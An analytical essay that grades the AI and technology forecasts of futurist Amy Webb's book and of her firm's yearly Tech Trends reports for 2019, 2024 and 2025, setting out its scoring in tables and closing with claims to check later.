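Webb's warning can't be graded because she said "could". If she had said "will", it would be a miss. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019, about 7% of its revenue that year, and the US government brought antitrust suits against Google and Facebook in late 2020. Yet between 2019 and 2021, revenue at Google's parent company rose from $162 billion to $258 billion, and Facebook's rose from $71 billion to $118 billion. The pandemic boosted online business, so these figures don't show that regulation was harmless, but they make serious damage unlikely.

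China's government hurt Alibaba, one of the Big Nine. It stopped the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant in November 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April. By the end of 2021, Alibaba's shares had fallen by more than half from their 2020 peak.

Webb made a better point to CXOTalk when she called country-level AI regulation "a terrible idea" because specific rules would end up outdated or impossible to implement. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did age quickly, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. But they succeeded in adding them, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the companies that make these models.

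| Claim | Test | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA forms in 2023 (optimistic) | Democratic governments and several G-MAFIA companies set AI standards in one body by the end of 2023 | Summits and voluntary promises, but no joint body | Miss |
| Public money frees AI companies from shareholder pressure (optimistic) | US government funding replaces investors' money as the main support by the end of 2023 | Private investors still pay for most of it | Miss |
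| Operating systems lock in personal data (darker scenarios) | Users cannot practically move their data between rival systems in 2029 | Lock-in persists, but European law has loosened it | Not yet due |
| Applezon (darker scenarios) | Apple and Amazon share an operating system by the end of 2029 | No sign of one | Not yet due |
| Chief AI officers run large companies (darker scenarios) | They head most large companies by the end of 2029 | The post is common, but chief executives remain in charge | Not yet due |
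| Amazon owns low-income public housing (darker scenarios) | It owns such housing by the end of 2029 | It finances affordable homes | Not yet due |
| PDR (all scenarios) | One record joins six of eight kinds of data for most adults in the US or China by the end of 2029 | Only partial equivalents | Not yet due |
| AGI arrives in the 2040s | The first AGI appears between 2040 and 2049 | Progress suggests an earlier date | Not yet due |
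| China controls America's digital systems (pragmatic) or exterminates its people (catastrophic) | Either happens by 2069 | Neither has happened | Not yet due |
| Regulation "could" badly damage the US companies | None, because of "could" | Their revenue grew strongly through 2021 | Ungradeable |

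## The AI forecasts in the yearly Tech Trends reports

Webb used her yearly reports to tell executives which technologies to plan for over the next few years. Their forecasts can therefore be checked much sooner than those in her book, and most of those with dates can be checked already.

### How the reports were built

The Future Today Institute's *2019 Tech Trends Report* describes a six-step method. Staff look for weak signals, meaning early hints of change at the fringes of research or society. They sort these into patterns, decide which patterns are real trends and estimate when each will arrive. Then they write scenarios and work backwards from the outcome a client wants.

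A full entry explains the trend, gives examples, describes what comes next and names organisations to watch. It also shows how many years the trend has been on the list. A meter shows whether readers should act now, let the trend inform their strategy, keep watching or come back later.

The list grew from 225 trends in 2018 to 315 in 2019. The firm called this a 30% increase, but it was 40%. The list had reached 666 trends by 2023, according to an interview with Webb by Quartz contributor Felix Zeltner, and had nearly 700 in 2024. AI took up several pages of the first report, and by 2024 it had its own volume with more than 100 trends.

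A list of 700 topics will include some successes regardless of the forecasters' skill, which is why Luu distrusted long lists of predictions. The 2019 edition included capsule networks, a new type of neural network that the firm said could cut errors by as much as half. It listed them among the most important trends for farming, beauty companies and the building trades. Researchers have since largely moved on, but the entry isn't wrong, because the firm didn't commit to any outcome by naming the topic. Only claims with a date or a clear direction can be graded.

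### The 2019 edition

The 2019 sample contains eleven forecasts from the opening takeaways and the chapters on AI and on recognition technologies, such as face and voice recognition. It includes every AI forecast that states a date or period. It leaves out a forecast about Bluetooth beacons and other people's plans that the firm only relayed, such as Tesla's promise of a new chip.

| Forecast | Outcome | Grade |
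|---|---|---|
| About half of interactions with computers use voice by the end of 2020 | People still mostly typed and tapped | Miss |
| Half of all searches use voice by 2020 | Voice remained a minority of searches | Miss |
| 40% of US households own a smart speaker in 2019 | NPR and Edison Research found that about 24% of adults did | Miss |
| Software that writes up data in words is standard in most business analytics platforms in 2019 | Often an add-on; Microsoft built it into Power BI in 2020 | Partial |
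| More marketplaces for AI algorithms open in 2019 | Google opened a test version of its AI Hub | Hit |
| More devices respond to body movement in 2019 | Google's Pixel 4 phone responded to hand waves | Hit |
| Face recognition meets legal challenges in 2019 | An appeals court let a suit against Facebook go ahead | Hit |
| Researchers try to train AI on long tasks by splitting them into levels, "in 2019 and beyond" | They did, as they had for years | Hit |
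| Language understanding advances in 2019 | Any small improvement would count | Ungradeable |
| Researchers push the limits of AI that keeps learning in 2019 | Any new research would count | Ungradeable |
| Digital assistants are everywhere "in 2018" | The year was over when the report came out | Ungradeable |

The three numerical forecasts were all about voice, and all three were wrong. The smart speaker figure is the least clear-cut, since some other surveys found higher ownership. The claim about searches had been circulating since 2014, when Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said that at least half of searches would use speech or images within five years. Webb's firm cited its own modelling, Google, Amazon and two research companies as sources for the voice figures.

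These misses could have cost readers money. The firm told publishers and other companies to prepare for "voice search optimization" and said first movers were likely to reap huge windfalls. Amazon moved first in smart speakers, and the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

The four correct forecasts were safer. Lawsuits over face recognition were already in the courts, and algorithm marketplaces were already opening. The forecast about assistants in 2018 appears to be left over from the previous edition.

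The 2019 edition also gave little warning of ChatGPT. Its entry on text generation covered turning company data into readable summaries. None of its 44 AI entries was about the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies the GPT models. In February 2019, a month after the date on Webb's introductory letter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. The entry on chatbots forecast that the next big advance would be regulatory, not technical. A California law did require some bots to identify themselves from July 2019, but the language models that followed mattered far more.

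Some of the firm's undated predictions were more impressive than most of its dated forecasts that came true, but a rule that counts only dated forecasts excludes them. The firm wrote that computers would soon start to write software, and GitHub's Copilot was doing some of this by 2021. It described systems that would respond to a search with a precise answer instead of a list of links, which is roughly what AI search does now. It also expected fake video to become a bigger problem.

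### The 2024 edition

The Future Today Institute's 2024 volume on AI has a page called "Likely Near Term Developments". All eleven forecasts on it are in the sample. Most have no date. Elsewhere in the volume, the firm often looks 18 to 24 months ahead, so a fair deadline for those is March 2026, two years after publication.

| Forecast | Outcome by March 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models become a cheap commodity and stop setting companies apart | Prices collapsed, but companies still paid extra for the best models | Partial |
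| Specialised products for fields such as law and medicine win business | Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, reached a valuation of $8 billion | Hit |
| Everyday language reduces reliance on graphical interfaces | Chatbots spread, mostly inside ordinary apps and websites | Partial |
| Coding assistants improve and more of them launch | Both happened, with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the new tools | Hit |
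| Generative AI leads to breakthroughs in proteins, antibodies and drugs | Protein and antibody design advanced, but regulators had approved no drug designed this way | Partial |
| The US presses allies harder to limit AI work with China | It sought tighter controls on chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan | Hit |
| The European Commission opens its AI Office | It did, in 2024 | Hit |
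| New US chip factories struggle with higher labour costs | TSMC's costs in Arizona ran well above those in Taiwan | Hit |
| Leading researchers quit Google, OpenAI and Meta to start companies | Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI, and Yann LeCun left Meta | Hit |
| Big technology companies keep consolidating the field in 2024 | Microsoft, Amazon and Google hired the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI | Hit |
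| More businesses adopt AI | Stanford's AI Index put use at 78% of organisations in 2024, up from 55% | Hit |

Eight hits, three partials and no misses is a very good score, but much of the page described things already under way. The Commission had formally created the AI Office in January 2024, before the report came out. TSMC had delayed its first Arizona factory in 2023 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers.

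The forecast that researchers would leave is the best of the eleven. The firm named three companies, and well-known people at two of them soon left to do what it had described.

The forecast about language interfaces could get a lower grade. The firm thought the change might produce new kinds of devices, but the best-known attempt, Humane's AI Pin, went on sale in April 2024 and was off the market within a year.

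The forecast about specialised products appears under the title "Large Reasoning Model", but its text is about selling AI to hospitals, law firms and architects. Six months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A grader who read only the title would wrongly credit Webb's firm with predicting that kind of model.

### The 2025 edition

The last report's main AI forecast was about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Future Today Strategy Group wrote that in 2025 agents would "execute complex processes" and transform industries. This forecast is rated partial. Agents did carry out complex processes in programming, where they were writing and testing code by the end of the year. But in a McKinsey survey that November, only 23% of organisations said they were scaling an agent system anywhere in the business, and another 39%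 were experimenting.

The firm also listed five upcoming events for 2025. Three were conferences already scheduled: Nvidia's in March, Google's in May and the World AI Conference in China in July. All three took place and featured the expected announcements, so they count as hits, though the rule used for the 2019 sample would have excluded them because they were other people's plans.

The fourth event was Nvidia's May results, which Webb's firm said "could" break records unless DeepSeek's cheap model reduced demand for chips. Revenue did reach a record, but the forecast allowed for either outcome, so it can't be graded. The fifth was Apple's new Siri with generative AI, due in June. Apple postponed it in March, the month the report came out, so that forecast was wrong.

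A chart also places 22 developments on a scale from now to more than 20 years ahead. According to its caption, generative AI will advance over the next several years, while more exotic kinds of computing, such as systems built from living brain cells, will come much later. None of the 22 forecasts can be graded, because the chart shows when each development will have an "impact" and the firm doesn't define that term. "Natural Language Processing 2.0" could mean almost anything, and "Chain-of-Thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps, was already in wide use. "Self-Improving AI Systems" is more interesting, but people could argue for years about whether it had arrived.

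| Sample | Hit | Partial | Miss | Ungradeable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 2024 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 2025 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 23 | 28 |
| All three | 15 | 5 | 4 | 26 | 50 |

Of the 24 forecasts that can be graded, 15 (about 63%) were hits. Counting each partial hit as half a hit raises the rate to 73%. Without the three conference forecasts, the two rates are 57% and 69%.

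All of these percentages are higher than the State of AI Report's 48% and 57%, but they don't show that Webb's firm forecasts better. Its forecasts were easier, because most of its hits predicted that something readers could already see would continue. The samples are also small, so regrading two or three borderline forecasts would change the percentages noticeably.

The contents pages of Webb's 2019 report and of the 2024 and 2025 AI volumes list no section that scores earlier forecasts. The closest thing is a count of the years each trend has been on the list, which measures how long the firm has been interested in it. When Zeltner asked Webb in 2023 what had surprised her or challenged her predictions, she replied, "My job is never to be surprised," and then mentioned the rush of money into generative AI.

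### Planning or prediction?

The Future Today Strategy Group would say that grading its forecasts misses the point. In its 2025 executive summary, Webb wrote, "This report isn't designed to predict the future," and described the goal as making the right decisions now. In the AI volume, she and her co-author wrote that leaders need "a strategic compass, not a crystal ball".

A report can help a company prepare even if some of its forecasts are wrong, and Webb admits uncertainty more readily than many futurists do.

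But the reports contain many predictions. One of the six steps in the 2019 method is "Calculate the ETA", meaning a trend's time of arrival. A headline in the 2024 volume said that AI would disrupt every industry within five years. The same volume says "We predict a chip shortage", one page after describing shortages as routine. In the 2025 summary, Webb's letter about not predicting the future also says that the next five years will determine the long-term fate of civilisation, and her biography credits the firm with "predictive scenarios".

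A more serious problem with the planning defence is that advice to act now is only good if the trend is coming soon. A publisher that rebuilt its website for voice search in 2019 was planning, as the firm recommended, but the plan was poor because the forecast behind it was wrong. The defence works better for entries where the advice is only to keep watch.

### The funeral at SXSW

Webb ended the series in March 2026 at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, Texas, where she had presented her trends for 15 years. According to Creative Salon, she held a mock funeral for the report on stage. She then introduced its replacement, the *Convergence Outlook*, as described in Mediaweek's *SXSW 2026 day four* (2026).

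Her reason was that the format suited a slower and more predictable world. House of Communication's *Connection in the Age of Emotional Outsourcing* (2026) reports her argument that isolated trends can't explain a world where everything collides at once. The new report is about convergences, in which technologies combine with forces such as money, geopolitics, climate and human behaviour. Webb told Masters of Scale, a business podcast, that a convergence produces something that didn't exist before, and that leaders tend to miss it.

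The interviewer in Masters of Scale's *The deep AI shifts that will reshape our lives* asked Webb whether the *Outlook* was just the trends report under a new name. It partly is, since FTSG still calls trend analysis "essential" on the *Outlook*'s page. Convergence was not a new idea either. Webb was already warning readers in 2019 not to follow trends one at a time, and the first takeaway of the 2025 report was the convergence of AI, sensors and biotechnology, which she calls "living intelligence".

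The bigger change may be how certain the firm sounds. VML's *SXSW 2026* (2026) quotes Webb as saying that a trend reveals what is changing, while a convergence "indicates what will become inevitable". This is hard to reconcile with a report that isn't meant to predict. If a convergence is inevitable, the forecast is wrong if it fails to appear, so the *Outlook* should be easier to grade than the reports it replaced, provided the firm gives dates.

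### Forecasts to grade later

Webb's comments on companies' use of AI in 2026 can be turned into forecasts. Fortune (2026) reported her view that disappointing results had not slowed spending, and cited a survey in which 90% of companies were raising their AI budgets. She also said that the more a company uses these tools, the more generic its ideas become. A 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser provides some support for this, as stories written with AI's help were more alike than those written without it.

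Two claims from the earlier reports are also still unresolved. One is the 2024 headline about every industry. The other is the 2025 summary's forecast that more than 125 billion connected devices will be producing data by 2030. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 21 billion at the end of 2025, so the forecast will almost certainly be wrong unless the definition of a device changes.

| Claim | Test |
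|---|---|
| Companies keep spending on AI despite disappointing results (2026) | In surveys at the end of 2027, most companies report returns below what they expected, and most are still raising their budgets |
| Heavy use of AI makes a company's ideas more generic (2026) | By the end of 2028, judges who don't know the source rate proposals from heavy users as more alike than those from light users in the same industry |
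| AI disrupts every industry within five years (2024) | By March 2029, AI has measurably changed jobs, prices or the leading companies in all 19 industries that the firm tracked in 2025 |
| More than 125 billion connected devices by 2030 (2025) | A published industry count passes that number by the end of 2030 |
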